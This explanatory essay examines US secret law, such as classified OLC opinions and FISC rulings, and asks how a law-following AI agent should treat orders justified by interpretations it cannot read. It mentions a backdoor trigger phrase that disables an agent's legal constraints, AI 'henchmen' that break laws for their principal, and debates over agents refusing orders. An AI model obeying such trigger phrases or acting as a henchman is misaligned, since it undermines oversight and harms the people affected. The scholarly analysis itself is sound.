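# Secret Law and AI Judgments of Legality

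## What secret law is and why it matters to an AI that must follow the law

Secret law consists of rules, or authoritative interpretations of rules, that govern what officials may do but that the government withholds from the public. In the United States, it comes mostly from national security work. Presidents sign unpublished directives, and intelligence agencies follow unpublished regulations. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on intelligence surveillance, also issue classified interpretations of public statutes. Officials act on these interpretations, which people outside the government may not learn about for years, if ever.

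Secret law now matters to the design of AI systems because some legal scholars want AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for the government. Such an agent has to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. If an official answers its doubts by citing a classified opinion that the agent cannot read, it is unclear what following the law would require. Secrecy might prevent agents from acting as a check on government at all, or it might only reduce the range of illegal orders they can recognize.

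### Hidden rules, hidden interpretations, hidden facts

*The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein 2016), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, is the fullest survey of the American material. Goitein counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. By this test, a guideline for how officials conduct all later raids is law, but a single order to carry out a raid is not. She calls a law secret whenever the public cannot see it, even if some members of Congress can, because legislators have little reason to start disputes that their voters will never hear about. An intelligence official might object that this definition is too wide, since a law shown to two congressional committees is not really secret. The wide definition is more useful for an AI agent, however, because an agent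 that knows only public sources cannot see laws hidden from the public.

The term "secret law" covers situations that affect an agent in different ways. In some, the rule itself is hidden. Presidents issue national security directives that carry the same legal force as executive orders, and they keep most of them from the public. In 2013 President Obama approved binding guidance on when the government could capture or kill terrorist suspects overseas, but published only a short fact sheet. The government released the guidance, heavily redacted, in July 2016 after nearly three years of litigation. An agent that had not seen such a directive could unknowingly break it or refuse an act that it authorised.

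A hidden interpretation is a withheld reading of a public statute, order or constitution. An agent that has the text may still be wrong about the law in force. Goitein's clearest case concerns executive orders, which presidents publish. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse persuaded the administration to declassify part of an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion on whether such orders limit a president. OLC had concluded that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has "modified or waived it", and need not tell anyone. The published order remains unchanged. One of the orders at issue restricted the surveillance of Americans abroad, and officials had recently cited it as a safeguard.

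Hidden facts are classified circumstances on which the legality of an act depends. For instance, the statute on intelligence surveillance requires probable cause that an American target is an agent of a foreign power. That standard is public, but almost nobody can see the evidence in a given case. Goitein, drawing on the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill, thinks this secrecy is easier to defend than secret interpretations of the law. A misguided operation may be over in days, whereas a misguided interpretation can govern thousands of operations and is hard to reverse. An AI agent that refused whenever it lacked a fact could do almost no intelligence work, so it has to take some facts on trust. It is much less clear whether it should trust secret interpretations in the same way.

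In practice, government lawyers write legal analysis around the details of an operation, and agencies then argue that they cannot release the analysis without exposing those details. Goitein accepts that this is often true of existing opinions but denies that it has to be. After leaks in 2013 exposed several FISC opinions, the court's judges began writing some of their rulings with publication in mind, and the legal reasoning could be separated from the operational details.

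### The Office of Legal Counsel and the surveillance court

A statute makes the Attorney General responsible for advising the president and the agencies on the law, and a regulation delegates that task to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An agency that is unsure whether a plan is legal asks OLC, which may answer in a formal memorandum, a letter, an email or a telephone call. The head of OLC said at a conference in 2015 that formal opinions were "a very small piece" of its work, and that its informal advice was just as authoritative. By long custom, the executive branch treats OLC's answers as binding, and many of the questions never reach a court.

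The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives its opinion to whoever asked for it. How widely the opinion is shared after that depends on its classification and on what the White House wants. For the most tightly held programmes, even the titles of the opinions may be restricted to a handful of officials. After the attacks of September 2001, the Justice Department refused to show its legal justification for the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programmes to the agency's own general counsel. The Obama administration at first withheld OLC's opinions on targeted killing from the congressional intelligence committees, then handed over some of them. So senior government lawyers have already faced the problem an AI would face if it had to act on an opinion it could not read.

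The FISC is an unusual court. Congress created it in 1978 to review government applications for foreign intelligence surveillance, and the Chief Justice picks its members from among sitting federal trial judges. In most cases the judges hear only from the executive branch, which files the applications, and the targets seldom learn that a case existed. The government can appeal a loss to a three-judge review court, but when it wins, the case usually ends. A company ordered to hand over data may contest the order, but Goitein found only one known challenge before 2013.

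In its first decades the court mostly decided whether the evidence against a particular target met the statutory standard, which produced little law. In 2004 the government began asking it to approve whole programmes, and the court began to settle what the surveillance statutes and the Constitution permit. At the end of that year Congress began requiring the Attorney General to send copies of significant opinions to the intelligence and judiciary committees. In 2015 the USA Freedom Act set up a panel of independent lawyers whom the judges can consult for a view other than the government's, though they may decide not to.

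### How an opinion stays hidden

On paper, the Freedom of Information Act forbids much secret law. It gives the public a right to request federal records and requires agencies to publish binding rules and interpretations of general application without waiting for a request. Agencies can still keep such law secret, mainly because of the act's exemptions.

Classification is the most straightforward of them. Under the executive order in force when Goitein wrote, an official could classify information if its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and the order made no exception for law. Judges almost never overrule an official's assessment of that risk. Goitein argues that a discussion of statutory text and precedent that contains no sensitive facts could not meet the standard. Courts have rarely had occasion to decide this, and have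 tended to accept that law and fact are too entangled to separate.

An opinion can also stay secret without being classified. The deliberative-process privilege protects drafts, recommendations and other documents in which officials debate a decision before making it. The Supreme Court has held that the privilege does not protect an agency's "working law", the interpretations the agency actually applies. Whether the government can use the privilege to withhold an OLC opinion therefore depends on whether the opinion counts as deliberation or working law. In January 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government, treating the OLC opinion before it as deliberation.

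In Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice, a digital rights group sought a 2010 OLC opinion. Wakeman (2014), in *D.C. Circuit*, reported that the opinion dealt with the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The court upheld the government's refusal to release it. The Justice Department's official summary of the ruling, *Elec. Frontier Found. v. DOJ* (2014), quotes the court's central finding that the opinion "amounts to advice offered by OLC for consideration by officials of the FBI". OLC could not make FBI policy, so its opinion could become the bureau's working law only if the bureau adopted it. Opila (2017), in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*, explains that the court found the FBI had never done so, and that because the privilege covered the whole document, the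 court did not need to decide which parts were properly classified or could be safely released. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2014.

Goitein objects that the court confused the FBI's decision about what to do with OLC's decision about what the law allows. The bureau's freedom to turn down a lawful option does not make OLC's legal answer tentative, just as a court's ruling is still binding when it leaves an agency with choices. She points out that OLC indexes its opinions, uses them as precedent and seldom reverses them. Hers seems the better description of how the office works, but it did not prevail. The awkward result is that an OLC opinion is binding law inside the executive branch but counts as advice when a member of the public asks to read it. An official who assures an AI agent that OLC has settled a question is relying on the opinion as binding law, even though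 the privilege that keeps it from public view depends on treating it as advice.

An agency can lose the privilege by expressly adopting an opinion, or when officials repeatedly cite its reasoning in public, though courts have set a high standard for both. Classification is a separate ground for withholding an opinion. The federal appeals court in New York held that the government could withhold classified OLC opinions whether or not they were working law.

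Since 2015, the USA Freedom Act has required the Director of National Intelligence to review every FISC opinion that includes a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable. The executive branch decides which opinions are significant, and it can meet the requirement by releasing a redacted copy or a summary.

### How much secret law there is

No complete count exists. Goitein assembled hers from information requests, litigation and conversations with officials.

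| Kind of law | Period | Withheld | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC opinions | 1998–2013 | at least 135 classified | 529 unclassified, not all of them published |
| Significant FISC opinions and orders | mid-2003 to mid-2013 | 25–30 still classified | at most 19 released |
| Presidential national security directives | Obama, to 2016 | 27 still unavailable | 41 known in all |
| International agreements | 2004–2014 | 807 secret | 42 per cent of all those concluded |

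The OLC row's figure of one classified opinion in five is a minimum, because Goitein worked from a log that omits the most highly classified opinions and a handful of partial lists that cover only some of them. Where the lists might overlap, she assumed they did. One chart, covering detention, interrogation, intelligence gathering and related subjects between 2002 and 2009, listed at least 74 opinions, memoranda or letters that were still entirely secret when she wrote.

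The figure also excludes unclassified opinions that OLC chose not to publish. In 2012 the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group whose work Goitein cites, identified 509 unclassified opinions from the previous fifteen years and found that 39 per cent were unpublished. The two counts cover nearly the same years, and together they suggest that about half of the office's known written opinions from that period were either classified or unpublished. That estimate doesn't include advice given by telephone.

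These numbers are at least ten years old, so they are a poor guide to how much is secret today. Other disclosures have been piecemeal. *Titles of 13 New “Secret Laws” Revealed*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how the group won the release of 13 more memo titles, while others on the same lists remained blacked out. After POGO appealed, OLC published four opinions it had earlier withheld, according to the group's *Office of Legal Counsel Publishes New “Secret Law” Opinions*. The Knight Institute's *Secret Law*, a page on that free-speech organisation's lawsuits, includes 96 opinions from the Nixon era, about half a century ago.

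### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the idea that an AI agent should refuse illegal orders. It concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but only within the law. It also would not use illegal means to carry out lawful orders. The proposal centres on the core of constitutional and criminal law and on basic tort law, not on every regulation, and it leaves room for an agent to run some legal risk.

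A law-following AI differs from what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, which is also loyal but treats law only as a risk of penalties for its principal. A henchman may obey many laws for that reason, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break any law when the expected gain to its principal exceeds the expected penalties. A classified opinion approving an act makes the henchman more willing to do it, since official legal cover makes prosecution unlikely and secrecy makes discovery unlikely. A law-following agent still has to ask whether the act is legal.

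Government is the priority case because the usual penalties work badly there. Immunity doctrines already shield officials and the state from many lawsuits, and an AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes an insolent prisoner by forging a doctor's note, so that the prisoner misses his medicine and his eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If the warden were an AI agent, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the statute, the state is immune in their example, and the staff were deceived. A larger worry is that a would-be dictator could use AI henchmen to replace the soldiers, police and clerks he would otherwise need, some of whom might refuse to go along. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues,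 2026) reports that participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but that few disputed its weakness against government agents.

Much of the proposal assumes that an agent can find the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up statutes and cases with search tools, track changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases. The workshop proceedings prefer law to moral values as a constraint on AI because legislatures enact it democratically, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, and settled procedures resolve disputes about it. A classified interpretation weakens all of this. The legislature may have passed the statute without knowing how the executive would read it, and the list of sources lacks the most important one. The dispute may never reach a judge who hears both sides, and a lawyer without the right clearance could not help the agent.

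Secrecy makes two open questions in O'Keefe and colleagues' research agenda harder, though neither question mentions interpretations of the law that the agent is not allowed to read. Question 4 is how an agent should decide whether an act would break the law. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but that might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and an agent ready to act on those could unsettle the legal order. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but that is harder when no court is ever likely to hear the matter. O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. Question 8 is whether a statute requiring agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. The president usually exercises that authority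 through the Attorney General and OLC.

### An order to process phone records

Suppose an AI agent works for an intelligence agency on a classified network, with access to the public statutes and published case law. An official tells it to process the phone records of millions of people, showing who called whom, when and for how long, and to pick out anyone in contact with certain suspects. The public statute allows the government to obtain records relevant to an investigation, but hardly any of these people have a connection to one. When the agent points this out, the official replies that a classified ruling permits the work and that the agent has no access to it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) secretly approved a programme of this kind in 2006.

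In this case the rule is public, but its interpretation is secret, as are some of the facts, such as who the suspects are. The agent cannot confirm that the ruling exists or that it covers this order. A mistake in either direction would be serious. If the ruling is real and sound, refusing lets a machine's reading of a statute block a programme that judges have approved. But if the agent complies whenever someone mentions a classified ruling, any official who knows this can remove the legal constraint by mentioning one.

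There are four main views of what the agent should do. It could accept the government's official reading as the law and process the records. It could judge the order by public law alone and refuse if the order fails. It could keep to fixed limits, such as a bar on mass surveillance, that apply whether or not the order is legal. Or it could wait until someone authorized to share the secret ruling shows it to the agent.

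## The case for accepting the government's own reading of the law

A human analyst who received the phone-records order would probably ask whether the lawyers had approved it, and start work if they had. On the deferential view, an AI agent should do the same. Once the president, the attorney general or the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has decided what a statute permits, the agent should treat the question as settled, even if it cannot read the decision.

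An agent that defers in this way is not an AI henchman, because it would still refuse an order that no official interpretation supports, or one that goes beyond the interpretation, however much its principal stood to gain. It gives up only the power to put its own reading of the law above that of the officials whose job is to interpret it.

### How an interpretation becomes binding

Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can execute a law without deciding what it means, so the duty includes the power to interpret it, and the president's interpretations bind the people who work under him. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an essay in Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith's newsletter, Executive Functions, sets out this reasoning before criticising the Trump administration's use of it. Bauer was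 President Obama's White House counsel, and Goldsmith headed OLC under George W. Bush.

Presidents are busy and often not lawyers, so they delegate legal questions. The attorney general has advised presidents and department heads on the law since the Judiciary Act of 1789. Under Executive Order 12146, agency heads who serve at the president's pleasure must bring their legal disputes with one another to the attorney general. The attorney general hands much of this work to OLC. The Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* lists arbitrating legal disputes within the executive branch among OLC's main functions. Agency lawyers then apply OLC's answers to their own cases.

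In *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, the law professor Trevor Morrison (2011) describes the customs that give OLC's answers their weight. Before answering, OLC asks the affected agencies for their views. It then gives what it takes to be the best reading of the law, not merely an arguable one. It does follow its own precedents, however, and may protect presidential power more than an outsider would. Its answer binds the executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules it, which Morrison says happens "virtually never".

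President Obama reportedly did so in 2011. The War Powers Resolution forbids the military to remain in "hostilities" for more than sixty days unless Congress authorises it, and the American air campaign in Libya appeared to pass that limit on 20 May. According to press accounts that Morrison discusses, OLC concluded, with the attorney general's support, that the campaign counted as hostilities. The national security law site Lawfare reports that Caroline Krass, OLC's acting head, and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, told Obama that he had to end or scale back the mission, but that he sided with Bauer and with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. The administration argued that American involvement had been too limited to count as hostilities since NATO took command in early April, although after that American warplanes had struck Libyan air defences about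 60 times and drones had fired missiles about 30 times.

Morrison thought such a process constitutional but worrying. The White House had reportedly collected opinions from several departments and treated OLC's as one among them. He argued that if presidents did this habitually, OLC would start adjusting its advice to suit them, and its approval would no longer reassure anyone. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors whom he criticises, saw no problem. They argued that OLC's job is to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies, and that when it declines, he may treat it as "just another adviser".

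An AI agent that followed this chain would have relied on OLC and refused to plan further strikes without a vote in Congress, then planned them after Obama's decision, though neither the statute nor the fighting had changed. A binding interpretation therefore settles the question inside the executive branch, whether or not it is correct. Defenders of deference can accept this, since a supreme court's mistakes also bind the courts below it.

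### Executive Order 14215 and the 2026 memorandum

In February 2025 President Trump made the principle a written rule. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), deals mostly with independent regulatory agencies, but section 7 applies to every executive branch employee. That section makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless the president authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

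An AI agent is not an employee under this order, because the order uses the civil service code's definition, which covers only officers and individuals appointed to government posts. The order does bind the people who configure and instruct the agent, however, so an official who instructed it to act on a contrary reading would be violating the order. Section 7 does not require an opinion to be public or even written down, so a classified opinion is as binding as a published one. Only the opinions of the president and the attorney general have this force, including those OLC issues as the attorney general's delegate. An agency lawyer's own view does not have it, and neither does an official's claim that a favourable opinion exists.

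The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate in accordance with law, policy and guidance. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or block the use of a system their personnel depend on, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to temporary waivers. According to AP, the memorandum came amid a dispute in which the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow every use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

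The same memorandum forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. It defines the chain of command as a line of authority that exists to accomplish "a lawful objective", but it does not specify who decides what is lawful. Under Executive Order 14215, the president and the attorney general do, because their readings of the law control the officials who run these systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's assurances on rights "lip service". That may be too harsh, because the ban on unlawful surveillance is an order from the president, but its strength depends entirely on how his lawyers read the surveillance statutes.

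Neither document settles whether an agency may use an agent that sometimes refuses orders. A company that could switch off its model from outside would clearly violate the memorandum. A model that tends to refuse illegal tasks is different if the agency was told about this before buying it, and the agency might even regard such refusals as part of operating in accordance with law. An agent that rejected the attorney general's reading would be harder to call steerable. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be further rules on how AI must treat secret law that the public cannot check.

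### The reasons for deferring

The same statutes apply to several agencies, and if each agency followed its own lawyers, the same act could be legal at the FBI and illegal at the National Security Agency. A single official reading prevents that. AI agents would increase the need for one, because the White House has told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors. If every model acted on its own reading of a surveillance statute, the limits on government would depend on which company's model an agency had bought, and might change with a software update.

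If an official also refuses work because he misreads the law, a superior can argue with him or replace him. But a single AI model may run as thousands of copies, all of which would stop work over the same misreading. O'Keefe and colleagues, who favour law-following agents, worry that one district judge might change how every such agent in the country reads the law. They suggest sending such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges first. A company that trains the model would have a similar power over government, without a judge's public duties.

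Deference also leaves legal judgment with the people who have the facts. OLC can ask an agency what a programme collects and who sees the results, and it can hear from departments that disagree. An AI agent that knows only the public statute may refuse to work on a lawful programme because it misunderstands what the programme does. If the agent refused until it saw the classified opinion, the government would have to put its most sensitive legal work on more computer systems, maintained by more people, and each added copy could leak.

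On many questions, there is also no better authority available. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) points out that the executive must routinely decide the scope of its own constitutional powers where no court has given guidance. Officials still have to act, and OLC's answer at least comes from an office with precedents and a tradition of considered advice.

The argument from elections is weaker. Section 1 of Executive Order 14215 justifies presidential control on the grounds that the president is "regularly elected by and accountable to the American people". Nobody elects an AI agent, so an agent that overrules officials seems to take power away from voters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the federal workforce cites a poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump that they considered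 bad policy. But an agent that refuses only illegal orders would carry that order out. And although election gives the president authority to decide how to interpret the law, voters have little chance to hold him to account for an interpretation he keeps secret.

### What human officials get from good-faith reliance

The law already lets human officials rely on official legal advice. Section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 gives a defence to personnel who interrogated suspected foreign terrorists. The defence covers only practices that the government had officially authorised and determined to be lawful at the time (text from CustomsMobile). It also requires that the official did not know the practices were unlawful, and that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "should be an important factor" in judging what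 such a person would have known (text from FindLaw). The section grants no immunity from prosecution.

Outside that setting, the rules are less certain. In *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation*, Price asks what should happen when executive lawyers advise that the Constitution frees officials from a statute and a court later disagrees. Price, who once worked at OLC, starts from the paradox that protecting officials who rely on advice encourages them to ask for it but also encourages their superiors to corrupt it. The case for protection rests on fairness and on the executive's traditional authority to interpret the Constitution for itself, but it conflicts with what he calls the antisuspending principle, which holds that the executive must not have unchecked power to set aside the laws that bind it.

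Price would make an official's protection depend on who gave the legal advice. In a prosecution or a civil enforcement action by the government, a signed opinion from OLC or the attorney general would protect the official if its conclusions were objectively reasonable. Any other directive, even one from the president, would protect the official only if it closely followed earlier OLC or attorney general opinions or the court found it correct. In a private suit for damages, the advice would provide no special defence. Price presents this as the best way to extend existing case law, which has not settled the matter.

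Little of the reasoning applies to an AI. Reliance is a defence for someone whose act may well have been illegal, so it cannot show that an official opinion makes an act legal. The defence spares people from punishment for trusting their government, but an AI agent faces no punishment. Nor does an agent need an incentive to seek advice, because its designers can make it ask. Since fairness to the subordinate is no longer a concern, the antisuspending principle carries more weight. A human interrogator who reads a doubtful opinion has to consider whether a court will later find it unreasonable, so the statute keeps some force. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Goldsmith's description of the criminal threat to subordinates as "a very powerful check" on the executive. If an agent defers automatically, an opinion removes the statute's force until someone withdraws the opinion.

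The limits on the human defence are a more useful model. Section 1004 depends partly on whether an ordinary person would have known that the practices were unlawful, and an agent could apply that test without reading any classified opinion. A sensible version of deference would therefore exclude manifestly unlawful orders. An assurance that OLC has approved shooting peaceful demonstrators, for example, should carry no weight with the agent. Price's requirement that an opinion's conclusions be reasonable is harder to adopt, because an agent that cannot see the opinion may not know its exact conclusions.

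### Could Congress require an agent to refuse?

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution would allow Congress to require, by statute, that the executive use AI agents that refuse illegal orders even when the president has declared those orders legal.

The case against Congress requiring AI agents to refuse orders they judge illegal begins with the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president. In *Command and Control*, Lawson (2023) argues that this power belongs to the president and not to officers whom Congress creates. Lawson also thinks the power to fire subordinates is too weak to secure it, because a dismissed subordinate's actions stay in force until someone repeals them. A law-following agent would be harder to control than an independent official, because the president could replace the official with someone who shared his reading of the law, while the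 statute would make every replacement agent refuse as well. Where the president claims powers that Congress cannot limit, such as the command of troops, a legislated refusal would look like an attempt to settle a constitutional dispute through procurement.

On the other side, the president's power to interpret the laws comes from a duty to execute them faithfully. It would be strange if that duty let him override the laws at will, or barred Congress from guarding against this. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though O'Keefe and colleagues find the extent of that right unclear. Congress also regulates executive legal work. Clarke and Epps cite a statute requiring the attorney general to report to Congress when the Justice Department declines to enforce or defend a law on constitutional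 grounds. The Contrarian's *Let's fire all the lawyers* quotes statutes that forbid Defense Department staff to interfere with the independent advice of military lawyers. These statutes are imperfect precedents because they protect reporting and advice but leave the final decision with the president.

Congress's best argument may be that an AI agent is equipment. Congress pays for the government's tools and can attach conditions to them, and a president who cannot use an AI for some task may still assign it to people, who remain bound by his interpretation of the law. This argument would weaken as agencies came to depend on agents, because if only agents could do a job, their refusal would amount to a veto. A narrow statute would stand the best chance. It would make agents refuse clear violations of laws whose validity nobody disputes, and let a named official take over the task. An agent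 that acted on its own theory of presidential power would be much harder to defend.

### The independence of the lawyers

An AI agent that defers to government lawyers is only as lawful as those lawyers are. They have sometimes refused a president something he badly wanted. Morrison recalls that Goldsmith, then the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and the leaders of the Justice Department would not certify a warrantless surveillance programme that they thought illegal. They were apparently ready to resign over it before the White House agreed to changes. The programme was secret and the dispute took place inside the government, so legal review can work without public scrutiny, though in this case it worked because the lawyers were prepared to lose their jobs.

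Executive Functions argues that the second Trump administration set out to remove this kind of resistance. Its account begins with the February 2025 dismissal of the judge advocates general, the top lawyers in each military service. It counts three dismissals, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump removed two, the Army's and the Air Force's; the Navy's had retired weeks earlier. The essay describes the dismissals as part of a wider pattern in which the administration chose its senior lawyers for personal loyalty, moved legal decisions from OLC to the White House, and issued directives, including Executive Order 14215, that made the president's view binding. The administration's order on birthright citizenship contradicted an existing OLC opinion. Clarke and Epps also think the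 administration appears to have bypassed the Justice Department's normal legal review.

The essay accepts the president's role as chief interpreter of law for the executive branch, a principle it describes as old and well supported. But it argues that earlier presidents let somewhat detached lawyers check their plans, and that a president who declares his wishes lawful without first consulting the law is not following it.

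Hegseth answered that he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not exist to be "roadblocks". He later called for "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice", according to Joint Base San Antonio, an official military site. Another defender, Mark Paoletta, general counsel of the White House budget office, complained that too many lawyers in Trump's first term had disagreed with the president and tried to thwart him. A more careful, structural argument in a Breaking Defense opinion article is that the military's legal corps selects its own leaders behind closed doors, so only dismissal can settle a conflict between their reading of the law and an administration's policy.

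These replies have some force, since a president may choose his advisers and lawyers can be wrong or obstructive. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles, apart from the dismissals, prevent military lawyers in tactical units from stopping misuse of the armed forces. But Hegseth gave no example of bad advice in the remarks his critics quote, and Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (2026) describes the dismissals as made without cause. More than a dozen current and former defence officials told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that they took the dismissals as a first warning. Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* accepts civilian control of the military but contrasts the "roadblocks" remark with the statutes that protect independent legal advice.

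Judge advocates advise commanders on particular operations, while OLC's lawyers write its opinions, and an agent told that the lawyers have cleared an order may be relying on both groups. It would receive the same assurance whether the lawyer had studied the question for weeks or had approved the order to keep his job. Deference would even add to the pressure on the lawyers because, as Price argues, a president gains more by securing the opinion he wants when that opinion can do more. He would gain a great deal from one that could set thousands of agents to work.

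Defenders can reply that it is up to courts, Congress and voters to deal with bad government lawyers. That is a good answer for public programmes but a poor one for classified programmes, which these bodies see late or not at all. An agent could protect itself a little by borrowing Price's scale and giving more weight to a signed OLC opinion than to an unwritten White House approval. But under Executive Order 14215, the president's own opinion controls no matter how he arrived at it.

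### What the agent does with the phone records

In the phone-records case, the official cites a ruling of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). This strengthens the case for deference because the president cannot dismiss the court's judges, although they probably heard only the government's side. The order is also not manifestly unlawful, because an ordinary person might be shocked to learn of the programme but would not know without legal advice that a statute on "relevant" records forbids it.

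The agent should therefore process the records, even though it reads the statute differently. Before it starts, it can reasonably ask which court issued the ruling and when, and ask an official with authority over the programme to confirm in writing that the order falls within it. The agent can check that the ruling exists without challenging the court's interpretation, because an official's bare mention of a ruling doesn't deserve the deference owed to an authoritative ruling itself. If the official next asks the agent to listen to the calls, it should refuse until someone identifies an authority that covers their content.

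If the court has misread the statute, the agent will keep processing the records of millions of people until the judges, Congress or the president stop it. Supporters of deference accept that risk because they think an AI that overrules judges would be more dangerous. Their position is harder to defend if the official cites only the unwritten approval of a White House lawyer whose predecessor lost the job for refusing to give it.

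## The case for judging by public law alone

An agent that deferred would process the phone records for as long as the secret ruling stood, and the people whose records it searched would never get to argue that the ruling was wrong. An agent that judged by public law alone would use only sources that anyone can read: the Constitution, statutes, published regulations and orders, and reported court decisions. If the order was unlawful under those sources, the agent would refuse it, even if an official replied that a classified interpretation allowed it.

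One practical argument for judging by public law alone comes from computer security. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that a model might contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal constraints. If an agent drops its legal objections whenever someone mentions a classified opinion, that mention works as such a phrase. Requiring written confirmation from a senior official makes the backdoor harder to use, but senior officials could still use it.

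### Why law has to be public

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the best-known argument for making laws public in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through the story of a king named Rex. As INFLIBNET's Indian teaching module *Lon L. Fuller* tells it, Rex repeals every law in his kingdom, makes new ones by trial and error, and at first keeps them secret. His subjects object because they want to know beforehand which acts will be illegal. Fuller draws eight requirements for lawmaking from Rex's failures, and one is that laws be made public.

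Fair warning matters little to people whose phone records the government searches, since they are not trying to avoid an offence. Fuller's book gives another reason for publishing laws that fits them better: when people cannot read the law, they have no check on officials who disregard it.

Fuller (1958) had already applied this thought to hidden interpretations in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, part of a debate about Nazi law with the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He mentions a report that a secret enactment had made the killings in the concentration camps "lawful", and asks whether anyone would want the postwar German courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws before deciding what rights citizens had. He adds that officials could also receive unpublished instructions that gave a published law an outrageous meaning, so that in a sense "the meaning of every law was 'secret'".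 He also writes that the threat of statutes legalising past crimes "robs every law on the books of some of its significance". The possibility of a secret interpretation has the same effect, because people who know that the government may have one cannot rely on any public limit.

Nazi Germany is an extreme case. Fuller thought that most societies controlled such practices through "the tacit restraints of legal decency", and an opinion that American government lawyers write by consulting their own precedents is very different from a verbal order to kill prisoners. But the public has to trust that those restraints worked, because it cannot check.

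In *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz goes beyond warning and accountability to argue that secret law also damages the relation between citizens and a state that acts in their name. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, refines Kutz's account by separating secret law from law that is merely obscure. Nelson does not think obscurity is necessarily a problem, but it becomes objectionable when it works against citizens' evident interest in being informed. An AI agent can easily tell the two apart, because it can find a regulation that hardly anyone has read but cannot find a classified opinion. The agent can therefore count everything the government has published as public law.

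Defenders of secrecy reply that many security rules are meant for officials, not citizens. A rule about which analysts may open a file requires nothing of citizens, and the analysts can read it. Fuller accepted part of this argument. According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, he thought secrecy might be justified for a law that did not regulate citizens' behaviour, and gave the example of research into a new military weapon. On the essay's interpretation, he allowed this only in something close to an emergency and may have had the Manhattan Project in mind.

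A secret interpretation of a surveillance statute fits that exception poorly. It can last for years, and although it directs only officials, it decides what they may do with other people's records. Fuller observed that officials often believe in good faith that unpublished directions are internal matters, even when the directions seriously affect citizens' rights. Letting outsiders read a rule can also help when the rule directs only officials. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article, credits public reasons with improving decisions and deterring abuses of authority. The reply also fails for an AI agent, because if officials are the audience for the interpretation, the agent that has to carry out the order is part of that audience, and it cannot read the interpretation either.

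An agent's designers can accept that secret law is law inside the executive branch and still decide that an agent meant to check the executive should ignore it. They don't need the stronger claim that some critics of secrecy make. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, defends secrecy for deliberation but writes that a legal system that hides its law may not "be said to exist". That may be true of a kingdom where Rex publishes nothing, but it is much less convincing about a country with a vast body of published law and some hundreds of classified opinions, which officials treat as binding.

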